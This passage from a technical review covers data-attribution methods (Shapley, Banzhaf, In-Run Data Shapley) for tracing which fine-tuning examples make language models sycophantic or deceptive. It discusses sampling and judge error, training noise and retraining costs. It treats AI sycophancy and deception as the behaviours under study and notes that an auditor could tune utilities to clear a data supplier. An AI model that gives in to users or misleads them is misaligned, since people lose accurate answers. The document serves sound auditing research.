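Models with the same average can also give in to users on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict the questions on which the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 gives in most. Predictions based on the model's previous training stage had a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those based on a sibling model trained differently from the same base. So a high score on one set of prompts may be a poor guide to the score on another, even if both sets are meant to measure sycophancy.

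### The sampling error of a judged rate

*SyPS* (2026) uses a judge to label each open-ended answer 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not. The average of these labels estimates the true rate of sycophancy, p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent prompts. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 prompts and 2 with 400.

A marginal contribution is the difference between two such rates, so if the two models are tested on separate prompts, its standard error is √2 times larger, or 5.7 and 2.8 points. One fine-tuning example among thousands will rarely change the rate by even one point. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 12,800 prompts for each model. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the error, because an unusually easy or hard prompt affects both.

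Averaging over many coalitions reduces the error from sampling answers, but not the error from the choice of prompts if every model gets the same ones. Randomness in training adds further noise.

Using more prompts does not remove the judge's mistakes. The judge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched the human majority on 275 of 299 answers, or 92%. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 8% of honest answers and misses 8% of sycophantic ones. It would then measure a true sycophancy rate of 20% as 24.8%, and a true rate of 10% as 16.4%. These errors do little harm to attribution, because they shrink every marginal contribution by the same factor of 0.84 and leave the ranking unchanged. Errors do more harm when their rate depends on the training data. If some examples make a model's honest answers friendlier, and the judge mistakes friendliness for sycophancy, attribution will wrongly identify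 those examples as causes of sycophancy. Repeating the scoring with a second judge or reward model can catch this.

### Why deception is harder to measure

A false answer does not establish deception, because the model may be mistaken. A judge cannot identify deception from the answer alone, because an honest answer and a deceptive one can have identical wording, as Bajwa and Poesio show.

Research on sycophancy suggests a partial solution. In one of the tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the model first answers a question without pressure, and a later switch counts as a failure only if the first answer was correct. A test for deception could similarly use two versions of each question, one neutral and one that gives the model a reason to mislead, such as a sales target. It would count the questions the model answers correctly in the neutral version and falsely in the other. Models also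 change their answers for no good reason, as Huang and Cai found with a neutral remark, so the test should include a second neutral version as a control.

This design makes coalitions hard to compare, because models trained on different data can answer different questions. If a model misleads on 10% of the questions it can answer, and a batch of training data raises the share it can answer from 60% to 90%, deceptive answers rise from 6% to 9% of all prompts. The batch gets a positive score for deception although it only added factual knowledge. Dividing by the number of answerable questions keeps the rate at 10%, but each coalition's utility is then measured on a different set of questions. The cleanest fix is to keep only the questions that every model answers correctly in the neutral version, but this leaves fewer prompts and increases the sampling error.

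### The case that semivalue scores are arbitrary

Diehl and Wilson argue that the axioms behind semivalues create a false impression of objectivity. The axioms apply once somebody has chosen a utility function, and several choices are usually defensible. Diehl and Wilson examine three:

- **How to treat small coalitions.** They imagine an analyst who fits a standard linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records the method has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a related method that does, or give such coalitions the same utility as no data at all.
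- **How to scale the measure.** Squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, but can produce different semivalues, just as percentages and log-odds can.
- **How to weigh different errors.** Their example is the cost of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct detection, which they vary from 1 to 1.5.

They tested these choices on five small datasets with simple regression models. On a credit dataset, changing the rule for small coalitions could shift the median record's Shapley value by about 5 times the average value, and some records' values by up to 15 times the average. This rule hardly affected Banzhaf rankings, because Banzhaf values give small coalitions little weight, but the other two choices made Banzhaf rankings about as unstable as Shapley rankings. Leave-one-out doesn't use small coalitions, and its ranking stays the same under any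 change of scale that preserves the order of the models.

An evaluator can manipulate the scores by trying many utilities and picking the one that most favours a chosen group. This takes little more computation than trying one utility, because the evaluator can reuse the same trained models. In a safety audit, a developer could do this to clear a data supplier of blame.

A change of utility can shift payouts a lot while a removal test still deletes mostly the same data. When Diehl and Wilson dropped the lowest-ranked 10% of records, the choice of utility changed the outcome for 2% to 5% of all records, so at least half of the deleted records were the same under every utility they tried. This much variation is tolerable for an auditor who wants a list of suspect records, but less so for someone whose payment depends on the result.

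### The spatial signature and R_p

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, offer a way to measure how sensitive scores are to the choice of utility. They start from two base utilities, u₁ and u₂, and consider every weighted mix α₁u₁ + α₂u₂. Because scores are linear in the utility, an example's score under a mix is the same mix of its scores under u₁ and u₂. Each training example can therefore be plotted as a point with those two scores as coordinates, and the points together form the dataset's *spatial signature*. Each mix corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the ranking under that mix is the order of the points along that direction.

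Suppose u₁ measures sycophancy on factual questions and u₂ measures it on moral ones. If training example G scores 3 on u₁ and 1 on u₂, while H scores 1 and 2, then G ranks higher when factual questions make up more than a third of the mix, and H ranks higher when they make up less.

The robustness measure R_p is the average angle the direction must turn before p pairs swap order, divided by 45 degrees, the largest value this average can take. The average reaches 45 degrees when all the points lie on one line. R_p is close to 1 when the ranking is stable and close to 0 when a slight turn changes it. With 100 examples there are 4,950 pairs, so R_500 is based on the turn needed to swap about a tenth of them.

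Tamine and colleagues computed the measure for eight binary classification datasets, using logistic regression and 100 training examples from each. Banzhaf rankings had the highest R_500 on all eight, and in most cases the highest R_p for larger p. On the credit data, R_500 was 0.82 for Banzhaf and 0.08 for Shapley. They also directly compared the rankings under accuracy with those under the F1 score, using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. On the credit data, the correlation was 0.87 for Banzhaf and −0.47 for Shapley. Shapley had the higher correlation on one dataset, at 0.67 compared with 0.40 for Banzhaf.

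They attribute this to the Banzhaf value's concentration on middle-sized coalitions, where the same examples tend to matter under each base utility. This explanation fits one of the two datasets they examined closely. On the other, the same examples mattered under each utility whatever the coalition size, and the choice of semivalue made little difference. Diehl and Wilson found no comparable advantage when they varied the penalty for false alarms, so the advantage is not a general property of the Banzhaf value.

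### How far this applies to language models

Neither paper tested a language model, but the problem of scale applies fully to language models because it comes from arithmetic. Anyone who chooses between loss, log-odds and percentages faces it. The spatial signature should apply too, since it needs only linearity. Once an auditor has trained the models for one utility, measuring a second on the same models costs little more unless the judging is expensive.

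The stability of Banzhaf rankings is much less certain to carry over to language models. It was observed mostly when switching between closely related measures such as accuracy and F1, whereas an auditor of language models often has to switch between a judged rate and a loss. The closest comparison in Tamine and colleagues' data is between accuracy and log-loss, the loss that classifiers usually minimise. Correlations between the rankings under these two measures ranged from −0.53 to 0.38 for Banzhaf and from −0.59 to 0.67 for Shapley. The analysis of R_p for classification metrics does not cover log-loss, so a high R_p does not imply that rankings will be stable under this switch.

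This is a serious warning for methods that use loss as a stand-in for behaviour, though 100 rows of tabular data are weak evidence of how large the problem is in a language model. An auditor can check for this problem by computing both the log-odds and the judged rate for the same retrained models and looking for examples that rank highly under both. The removal test should then use a judged rate on new prompts, because a measure that distorted the scores could distort the test in the same way.

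## Training noise and the cost of retraining

Two models trained on the same examples can differ in how often they give in to users. Training usually starts from random parameter values and processes the examples in small batches, in a random order. With a neural network, different starting points and orders lead to different final models, so the utility of a coalition is a random quantity. Wang and Jia define the true utility as the average over all possible runs. A single run gives this average plus an error with typical size (standard deviation) s.

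The error matters because marginal contributions are small. In the three-example fine-tuning set, example A's leave-one-out score, the difference between two models' utilities, is 3 percentage points. If s is 2 points, that difference has an error of √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 points, and about one pair of runs in seven would give A a negative score. In a set of thousands, a single example usually changes utility by much less than 3 points.

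### Rankings that change with the random seed

Wang and Jia first claimed that Banzhaf values withstand this noise better than other semivalues. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and mislabelled 10% of them. For each of three scores, they created 50,000 training sets, some of them repeated, and trained a small image classifier on each set five times with different random seeds. This produced five versions of each score. They then compared the versions' rankings of the images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

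The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. With leave-one-out or Shapley values, fewer than 10% of the images in the top half stayed there in all five runs, compared with about 6% expected from random rankings.

The design somewhat favours the Banzhaf value. Because the estimators for the two values use trained models differently, each Banzhaf score drew on all 50,000 coalitions, while each Shapley score averaged only about 25 marginal contributions. The five versions also shared the same coalitions, so the figure of 0.856 leaves out the disagreement that would come from drawing new ones, as an auditor repeating an analysis normally would.

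A stable ranking can still be wrong. Wang and Jia used data values to search for mislabelled examples, a task on which random flagging would achieve an F1 score of 0.10. Banzhaf values did best on six of the 13 datasets, Shapley values on three, a version of Beta Shapley on three and leave-one-out on one. On the three image datasets, the Banzhaf F1 scores were only 0.16 to 0.22, so about four in five of the flagged images had correct labels. Banzhaf values did better when used to give high-scoring examples more weight in training. They produced the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets, though the gain over equal weights was never more than 3.3 points.

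### The safety margin

Wang and Jia explain the stability of Banzhaf values with a theorem about pairs of players that the true utilities clearly separate. For players i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the difference U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j}) is how much more i would add to S than j would. The pair is *τ-distinguishable* if this difference, averaged over all such coalitions of a given size, is at least τ for every size. In the three-example set, A adds 30 − 5 = 25 points more than C when S is empty and 32 − 17 = 15 points more when S contains B, so A and C are 15-distinguishable.

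Noise changes the utilities of the 2^n coalitions. The length of the whole change is the square root of the sum of its squares. The *safety margin* is the smallest length that can reverse the ranking of a τ-distinguishable pair, or produce a tie, for any utility function. The theorem gives these margins:

- **Leave-one-out:** τ
- **Shapley:** τ(n − 1)/√(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k)), summed over k from 0 to n − 2, which is about 0.7τn for large n
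- **Banzhaf:** τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue

The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the noise, subject to a limit on its total size. The difference between two players' scores is a weighted sum of utilities, so the smallest change that reverses their ranking alters the utilities of the coalitions with the largest weights the most. A leave-one-out comparison depends on just two coalitions, so changing those two is enough. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, so the adversary has to change a great many of them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other choice of weights requires a larger total change to reverse a ranking.

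The published margins are too large by a factor of √2. For example, if the two utilities in a leave-one-out comparison differ by exactly τ, moving each τ/2 towards the other produces a tie. The length of this change is τ/√2, but the published margin is τ. The error arises because the proof includes the squared weights of coalitions that contain i but omits the equal ones for coalitions that contain j. It inflates every margin by the same factor, so the Banzhaf value still has the largest margin.

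### Worst-case noise and random noise

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of players, n, but so does the length of the noise vector. If the error on each of the 2^n coalitions has typical size s, the noise vector has length s × 2^(n/2). The guarantee therefore covers noise up to s = τ/2, or about 0.35τ with the corrected margin, regardless of the number of players.

In a large dataset, τ is tiny. Swapping one of 10,000 fine-tuning examples for another might change the rate of sycophancy by 0.01 points, and the theorem would then guarantee the order of those two examples only if s is below 0.005 points. τ is zero for some important pairs. For example, if any one of ten near-duplicates is enough to cause a behaviour, neither a near-duplicate nor an irrelevant example adds anything to the largest coalitions, so the theorem does not guarantee their order.

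Random seeds are much less damaging than an adversary, because their errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. If the errors on different coalitions are independent, the error in the difference between two exact scores is s times the length of the vector of weights. For ten players this gives:

| Semivalue | Published safety margin | Random error in the difference between two scores |
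| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | τ | 1.41s |
| Shapley | 5.8τ | 0.24s |
| Banzhaf | 16τ | 0.09s |

The Banzhaf value is still the most stable, but Shapley values also average out most of the noise. These figures apply when the auditor has trained a model for each of the 1,024 coalitions. Training a model for every coalition is impossible with thousands of players, and the error then depends mainly on how many models the auditor can train and how the estimator uses them.

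Wang and Jia chose a worst-case definition partly because real training noise is hard to describe. They show that even in a linear regression with a single parameter and a random starting value, the test error follows a distribution with no workable formula. Their definition also covers hardware faults, software bugs and deliberate tampering.

### Weighted Banzhaf values

Li and Yu (2023) replied in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* that the most robust semivalue depends on the kind of noise. They considered weighted Banzhaf values, in which a data point's probability t of joining a coalition need not be one half.

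Their model of noise multiplies n random factors, one for each player. A player's factor has variance a when the player is absent and variance b when it is present, and the covariance between the two is c. If c is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

t = (a − c)/(a + b − 2c)

When a and b are equal, t is one half, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. When a is larger than b, small coalitions are noisier, and t rises above one half, which gives more weight to larger ones. Here "most robust" means that this value has the lowest possible worst-case entropy (a measure of how uncertain the scores are) for a given noise structure, which is a different criterion from the safety margin.

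Li and Yu admit that real noise is unlikely to have this exact structure, but their experiments do not depend on it. They gave a fifth of the examples in each of 20 datasets a wrong label and estimated every score ten times with different seeds, using 400,000 trained models each time. Most datasets had 1,000 examples. The ranges across datasets were:

| Measure | Shapley | Ordinary Banzhaf | Best weighted Banzhaf |
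| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation between runs | 0.00 to 0.33 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| F1 score for finding wrong labels (chance is 0.20) | 0.21 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.81 | 0.40 to 0.87 |

The large gap between Shapley and Banzhaf appears on many datasets. It may be smaller under ordinary training, because Li and Yu trained each model for only one pass through the data. Training this way probably makes the outcome depend more on the order of the examples.

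The case for t = ½ is weaker. The ordinary Banzhaf value (t = ½) gave the most consistent ranking on only one dataset, and the best t ranged from 0 to 0.85. Some of the advantage of the best t over ½ comes from picking it out of 21 values after seeing the results, and an auditor would have to choose t in advance.

The most consistent t was not the best for finding wrong labels on any of the 20 datasets. On 2dplanes, for example, rankings were most consistent at t = 0.8, but t = 0.05 found the most wrong labels. A t of 0.05, which gives coalitions of about 50 examples out of 1,000, worked best on 13 datasets. This agrees with Kwon and Zou's finding that small coalitions reveal mislabelled examples most clearly. The same may not hold for data that make a language model sycophantic, especially if the model needs many such examples before it changes.

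### Noise in the data

Irrelevant training examples can change the scores of other examples even when training has no randomness. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, show this with a classifier that gives each test point the majority label of its five nearest training points. They added a cluster of randomly labelled points in one corner of a small two-dimensional dataset. The new points had Banzhaf values of zero and left those of the original points unchanged, but the total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than 25%.

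Shapley and Banzhaf values differ because they weight the smallest coalitions differently. A distant point gets a vote only if the coalition contains fewer than five nearer points. Such coalitions are a negligible share of all coalitions, so they hardly affect Banzhaf values, but they count for much more in Shapley values. An auditor with a lot of irrelevant data would prefer the Banzhaf value here.

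The same property can hide relevant data, as it does with large clusters of near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues examined a test point surrounded by many training points of its own class and found that those neighbours had Banzhaf values close to zero.

### Estimating scores from a sample of coalitions

The usual way to estimate Shapley values is *permutation sampling*. It puts the players in a random order, adds them to the training set one at a time, and retrains after each addition. A player's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over random orders. Each order requires training about n models and gives each player one marginal contribution. With m models in total, training noise leaves an error of about s√(2n/m) in each score.

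For Banzhaf values, Wang and Jia introduced *maximum sample reuse*, which makes every model count towards every player's score:

1. Form m coalitions by tossing a coin for each player in each coalition.
2. Train a model on each coalition and measure its utility.
3. For each player, take the average utility of the models trained with that player and subtract the average utility of the models trained without it.

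If the sample contains each of the eight coalitions of the three examples once, the average utility is 24.75 with A and 15.5 without it. The difference, 9.25, is A's Banzhaf value.

Training noise now leaves an error of about 2s/√m, which does not depend on the number of players. The error of permutation sampling is √(n/2) times as large, or about 32 times for the 2,000 images in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The choice of estimator therefore probably explains much of the gap between the correlations of 0.038 and 0.856.

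Wang and Jia also give a guarantee for utilities between 0 and 1. With n players, training (32/ε²) × ln(5n/δ) models is enough to keep the error of every score below ε with probability 1 − δ. For an error of one percentage point with 95% probability, this is 2.9 million models for 100 players and 4.4 million for 10,000. The bound covers the worst case, so typical errors are much smaller. Under the bound, halving ε quadruples the number of models, while adding players increases it only logarithmically. Estimating each score from its own pairs of models would multiply the requirement by roughly n.

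They proved that no other semivalue then used for data valuation could be written as a simple difference between two averages of this kind. The proof did not cover weights that form a geometric series. Weighted Banzhaf values have such weights, and Li and Yu extended the method to them by replacing the fair coin with one that lands heads with probability t.

Sample reuse has a second source of error, because the models with player i and the models without it also differ, by chance, in which other players they include. If the true utilities of random coalitions have standard deviation v, the total error is about 2√(s² + v²)/√m. Training several models on each coalition reduces only the s² part, so it is better to use a fixed number of training runs on new coalitions.

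This error could also explain the correlation of 0.856, because all five runs used the same coalitions and so shared whatever error came from v. If v were about 2.5 times s, rankings from different runs would correlate at about 0.85 even if every image had the same true Banzhaf value. A test with fresh coalitions in every run would rule this out.

Training more models does not remove every kind of noise. For noise of typical size s, Wang and Jia prove a bound that includes an error of 2s, however many models are trained. The error reaches 2s when the measured utility is too high by s for every model trained with example i and too low by s for every model trained without it. Random seeds don't produce that pattern, but an LLM judge could nearly produce it if it scores friendliness as sycophancy and example i makes the model friendlier.

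### Regression on random subsets

Banzhaf values also solve a regression problem. The regression codes each player as +½ if it belongs to a coalition and −½ if it does not, then uses least squares to find the weighted sum of these codes that best fits the utilities. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that the fitted weights are exactly the Banzhaf values when the regression includes all 2^n coalitions.

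With a sample of coalitions, regression can be far more accurate than sample reuse, because it accounts for the other players in each coalition, which removes much of the error from v. Liu and colleagues also drew coalitions in complementary pairs, with each player in exactly one of the two, which reduced the error further. On their largest problem, with 241 players and 20 evaluations per player, the median squared error relative to the squared size of the true values was 0.0012 for regression and 0.0553 for sample reuse. Regression's advantage disappeared when they added a lot of noise to the utilities, because regression cannot remove s.

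The players in these tests were a model's input features, not training examples. The method also needs more evaluations than players, so 10,000 training examples would require training more than 10,000 models.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, needed fewer models than ordinary regression would for reliable estimates, because they assumed that most training examples have no effect on any one prediction. They trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image they recorded the margin, the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. A *datamodel* predicts this margin by adding up one weight for each image the classifier was trained on. They fitted the weights with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. Datamodels fitted to 10,000 classifiers with the penalty predicted better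 than those fitted to all 300,000 without it.

As Wang and Jia point out, a datamodel's weights are Banzhaf values if each example is included in a training subset independently with probability one half and the weights are fitted without a penalty. Ilyas and colleagues used subsets of fixed size and a penalty, so their weights only approximate Banzhaf values.

Adding up a datamodel's scores for single examples can predict the effect of deleting a group, although counterexamples are possible in theory. When sets of 10 to 1,280 training images were deleted and the model was retrained, the change in the margin had a correlation of 0.96 with the datamodel's prediction. For about half of 300 test images, deleting 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the average classifier wrong. For a fifth of the test images, fewer than 40 deletions were enough, whereas the best competing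 method needed more than 600.

But each of these deletions targeted the classification of one image, and a behaviour that appears across many prompts may depend on far more of the training data. The classifiers were also exceptionally quick to train. Each took about 17 seconds, so a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day and all 300,000 in about a week.

### The number of models needed

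With maximum sample reuse, the standard error of a Banzhaf value is at least about 2s/√m. Suppose that s is 2 percentage points. This is not pessimistic, since measuring a 20% rate of sycophancy on 400 prompts gives a sampling error of that size before any training noise. If one fine-tuning run takes 20 minutes on one GPU, the requirements are:

| Standard error (percentage points) | Models | GPU time |
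| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 6 years |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 22 days |
| 0.5 | 64 | 21 hours |
| 1 | 16 | 5 hours |

Training 160,000 models would not be enough to reliably identify an example that changes the behaviour by 0.01 points, because the effect would be no larger than its standard error. Reducing the standard error to a third of the effect would take 1.44 million models. The need to train so many models is the main reason for methods that estimate scores from a single training run.

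Regression does not change these figures, because they count only training noise. Halving s would cut the number of models needed to a quarter. Log-odds on fixed answers avoid the error from sampling answers and may be less noisy than a judged rate, but they can rank the examples differently.

### Scoring groups of examples

Treating groups as players makes retraining more practical because a group can have a much larger effect than a single example. If 500 examples each raise sycophancy by 0.01 points and their effects add up, the group raises it by 5 points. Measuring the group's effect with the same relative precision as a single example's then requires 500², or 250,000, times fewer models. In practice, other requirements limit this reduction. For example, a regression needs more models than groups.

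Take a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, a budget of 200 models and s = 2 points. Counting training noise alone, the standard errors in percentage points are roughly:

| Groups | Examples per group | Banzhaf, by regression | Shapley, by permutation sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

At 20 minutes a run, this takes less than three days on one GPU. A group that raises sycophancy by 5 points would stand out with either semivalue. Noise is then a weaker reason to prefer the Banzhaf value, and the auditor can choose between the two based on how much the groups overlap. With only ten groups, the auditor could even train a model on each of the 1,024 coalitions, which gives a standard error of about 0.13 points for Banzhaf values and 0.43 for Shapley values.

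Predicting some of the utilities can further reduce the amount of training needed. *DUPRE* (2025) does this for datasets split among eight owners, using a measure of how similar two coalitions' data are. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf values based on predicted utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact values. The rankings agreed less closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.70, so owners with similar values could still swap ranks.

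The grouping has to bring together the examples that cause the behaviour. If an auditor splits the data into 20 random groups, each will contain about a twentieth of the harmful examples, and all the groups will get similar scores. A group that mixes examples like A, which teach the model to give in, with examples like C, which teach it to hold firm, can score near zero even though its examples strongly affect the behaviour. Grouping the data by source or topic is more promising, provided that the examples causing the behaviour share a source or topic.

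After finding a suspicious group, the auditor can split it and repeat the analysis, but the number of models needed rises quickly. Suppose that a group of 500 examples raises sycophancy by 8 points and that each example contributes equally. If the group is split into 20 batches of 25, each batch has an effect of 0.4 points, and measuring that with a standard error of 0.1 takes 1,600 models. A single example has an effect of 0.016 points, which would take a million models to measure with the same relative precision. With a budget of a few thousand fine-tuning runs, retraining can narrow the search to a few dozen examples. To go further, the auditor needs to use a method that takes less compute or read the remaining examples carefully.

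## Approximating semivalues from a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) proposes In-Run Data Shapley, a method that avoids retraining by scoring every example during one ordinary training run. The usual game requires a separately trained model for every coalition. In-Run Data Shapley replaces it with a much smaller game for each parameter update.

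### A game for every update

At each update, the training software takes a small batch of examples and computes how to change the parameters to lower the loss on them. In plain gradient descent, it adds up the examples' gradients, multiplies the sum by a small number η (the learning rate), and subtracts the result from the parameters.

The players in an update's game are the examples in its batch. A coalition S is a subset of the batch, and its utility is how much the loss on a chosen test text would fall if the update used only S. If the test text is a sycophantic answer, a high score means that the example made this answer more probable. (Wang, Mittal and colleagues define utility with the opposite sign.) By linearity, an example's score for the whole run is the sum of its scores in the updates where it appeared. By efficiency, the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the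 test loss during training.

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 coalitions, and a run may have hundreds of thousands of updates, so trying every coalition is out of the question. But a single update changes the parameters very little, so a Taylor expansion can predict the change in loss. Let g(i) be the gradient of the loss on example i, g(test) the gradient of the loss on the test text, and G(S) the sum of the gradients in S. Let H be the Hessian of the test loss, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how g(test) changes as the parameters move. Then

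U(S) ≈ η g(test)·G(S) − ½η² G(S)·H G(S)

The first-order version keeps only the first term. Each example then adds the same amount to every coalition, and its score is

φ(i) = η g(test)·g(i)

This dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on example i also lowers the loss on the test text. With both terms, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = η g(test)·g(i) − ½η² g(i)·H G(B)

where B is the whole batch. The extra term usually lowers an example's score when other examples in the batch push the model in the same direction.

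A model with one parameter, w, shows the difference. Suppose w starts at 0, the loss on the test answer is ½(1 − w)², and A and B are identical training examples with this same loss. The learning rate is 0.5, which is unrealistically large. If A and B are in the same batch, w moves from 0 to 1 and the test loss falls by 0.5. Either example alone would move w to 0.5 and lower the test loss by 0.375. The first-order method gives each example a score of 0.5, so the scores add up to twice the real fall. The second-order method gives each example the correct score, 0.25.

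The first-order score is the same as the idealised form of TracIn, an attribution method from 2020 that adds up these dot products over a training run. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Wang, Mittal and colleagues note that this ideal had been described as "computationally infeasible". The practical version of TracIn used only a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and was implemented only for the last linear layer. In-Run Data Shapley lets the ideal score be interpreted as a Shapley value and, more importantly, makes it efficient to compute.

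### The ghost dot product

Training software normally computes only the summed gradient of a batch. Keeping a separate gradient for each of 16 examples in a model with 124 million parameters would require storing almost 2 billion numbers. The *ghost dot product* gives the same scores without forming the separate gradients.

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights. Training already computes a, as well as a vector b that contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For a single token, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output k is a(j) × b(k). The dot product of two such gradients, one from example i and one from the test text, therefore simplifies to

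(a_i · a_test) × (b_i · b_test)

In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this takes fewer than 4,000 multiplications instead of 2.4 million. A longer text has one a and one b for each token, and the calculation must cover every pair of tokens from the two texts. With long texts and small layers, forming the gradients can therefore take less computation.

The test text passes through the model together with the training batch, but the software leaves the test text's gradient out of the update. The second-order score needs only one more backward pass (the step that computes gradients) for the whole batch, because H G(B) is the same for every example.

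### Shapley and Banzhaf values coincide

Wang, Mittal and colleagues prove their formulas for the Shapley value only. The following derivation extends them to the other semivalues.

In the first-order game, an example's marginal contribution is η g(test)·g(i) for every coalition. The weights of a semivalue add up to 1, so every semivalue, including Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out, gives the example this same score.

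The second-order game adds interactions between pairs of examples. Its utility has the form

U(S) = Σ a(i) + Σ b(i, j)

where the first sum runs over the examples in S and the second over the pairs in S. Here a(i) is the effect of example i alone, and b(i, j) = −η² g(i)·H g(j) is its interaction with example j. When i joins a coalition, it adds a(i) plus b(i, j) for every j already there. A semivalue averages this over coalitions, so its weights matter only through q, the average share of the other players that a coalition contains:

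φ(i) = a(i) + q × Σ b(i, j), summed over all j other than i

| Semivalue | q | Score of A and of B in the one-parameter example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.125 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 0.8 | 0.175 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.2 | 0.325 |

Under both Shapley and Banzhaf weights, a coalition contains half of the other examples on average. Both values therefore include an example's own effect plus half of each of its interactions, while leave-one-out includes each interaction in full. This holds for every update, so it also holds for the sum over the run.

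Shapley and Banzhaf values begin to differ when three players interact. Each player then gets a third of the three-way interaction under Shapley and a quarter under Banzhaf. In the three-example fine-tuning set, the three-way interaction is 9 points, which is why A has a Shapley value of 10 and a Banzhaf value of 9.25. In games based on retraining, there can be many large interactions of this kind, so the two values can still rank examples very differently.

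The Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical in In-Run Data Shapley, the single-run method, so the Banzhaf value's safety margin is no reason to prefer it there.

### GPT-2 trained on the Pile

Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. On one GPU, training with first-order scoring took nearly the same time as ordinary training, and second-order scoring took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing a separate gradient for each example.

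To test the Taylor expansion, they took 20 random subsets of a batch and compared the predicted change in loss with the real one. They discarded 20% of the errors as outliers, because the relative error becomes very large when the real change is close to zero. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the average error was generally below 10% for the first-order version and below 4% for the second-order version. At 0.001, it was below 5% and 2%. These figures are for single updates, so they do not show whether the scores predict what happens when somebody deletes examples and retrains the model.

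One experiment did involve deletion and retraining. The utility was performance on a general validation set. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores, meaning they made the model worse on balance. Some of these texts were blank or full of meaningless numbers, while others looked normal. A new model trained without the negative-scoring texts needed about 25% fewer updates to reach a test loss of 3.75.

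This was a small run. The paper describes the dataset as about 10 billion tokens, but the model was scored over 20,000 updates, which cover at most 330 million tokens at the stated batch size. The project page for *Data Shapley in One Training Run* gives about 160 million.

The result suggests that In-Run scores can find useless text, but it is weak evidence that they can trace a behaviour. The comparison was with the original run, not with random deletion, and blank pages would slow learning on almost any measure. A behaviour such as sycophancy may depend on texts that are otherwise good training data.

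Influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out scores from the final model, also found texts whose removal sped up training, though the gain was slightly smaller. In another test, GPT-4 wrote new texts on topics similar to those of three training texts. On average, the source text ranked about 142nd out of 320,000 by second-order In-Run score, 292nd by influence function and 20,917th by word matching. When GPT-4 heavily paraphrased the source instead, word matching did best, with an average rank of 1.6, compared with 32 for In-Run scores and 39 for influence functions.

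The comparison is somewhat unfair to influence functions, because Wang, Mittal and colleagues computed them only for the last linear layers. It doesn't show how In-Run scores compare with influence functions computed for the whole network.

### The version for the Adam optimiser

Developers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so each parameter gets its own step size. The GPT-2 model above was also trained with AdamW, although its scores were computed as if it had been trained with plain gradient descent.

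Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derive a version for Adam by treating the running averages from earlier updates as fixed. After further simplification, the score for one update is

φ(i) ≈ η g(test)·(c₁m/A) + η g(test)·(c₂g(i)/A)

Here m is the running average of past gradients, A is roughly the square root of the running average of their squares, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The division is separate for each parameter. The second term is the earlier dot product with the parameters weighted differently, so the ghost dot product still works.

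The first term is the same for every example in the batch, so even an example with a gradient of zero would get credit for the momentum that earlier examples built up, which conflicts with the dummy-player axiom. The term does not affect rankings within a batch but can affect them between batches, so an auditor would probably do better to leave it out.

On GPT-2 small, the method ran at 95.1% of the speed of ordinary training and used practically no extra memory. Its scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the real effect of a single Adam update, compared with 0.84 for the formula that assumes plain gradient descent. Elsewhere in the paper, Ding and colleagues report correlations of 0.11 and 0.74 for the gradient descent formula, so the size of its mismatch is unclear. The ghost approximation had a correlation of 0.98 with the full Adam formula, but only 0.75 in the first ten updates.

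Ding and colleagues also argue that the value of data depends on the optimiser. They estimated Shapley values by retraining, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. But noise alone could produce a correlation this low, since Wang and Jia found a correlation of 0.038 between Shapley rankings from different seeds with the same optimiser. Comparing two sets of Adam runs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the optimiser.

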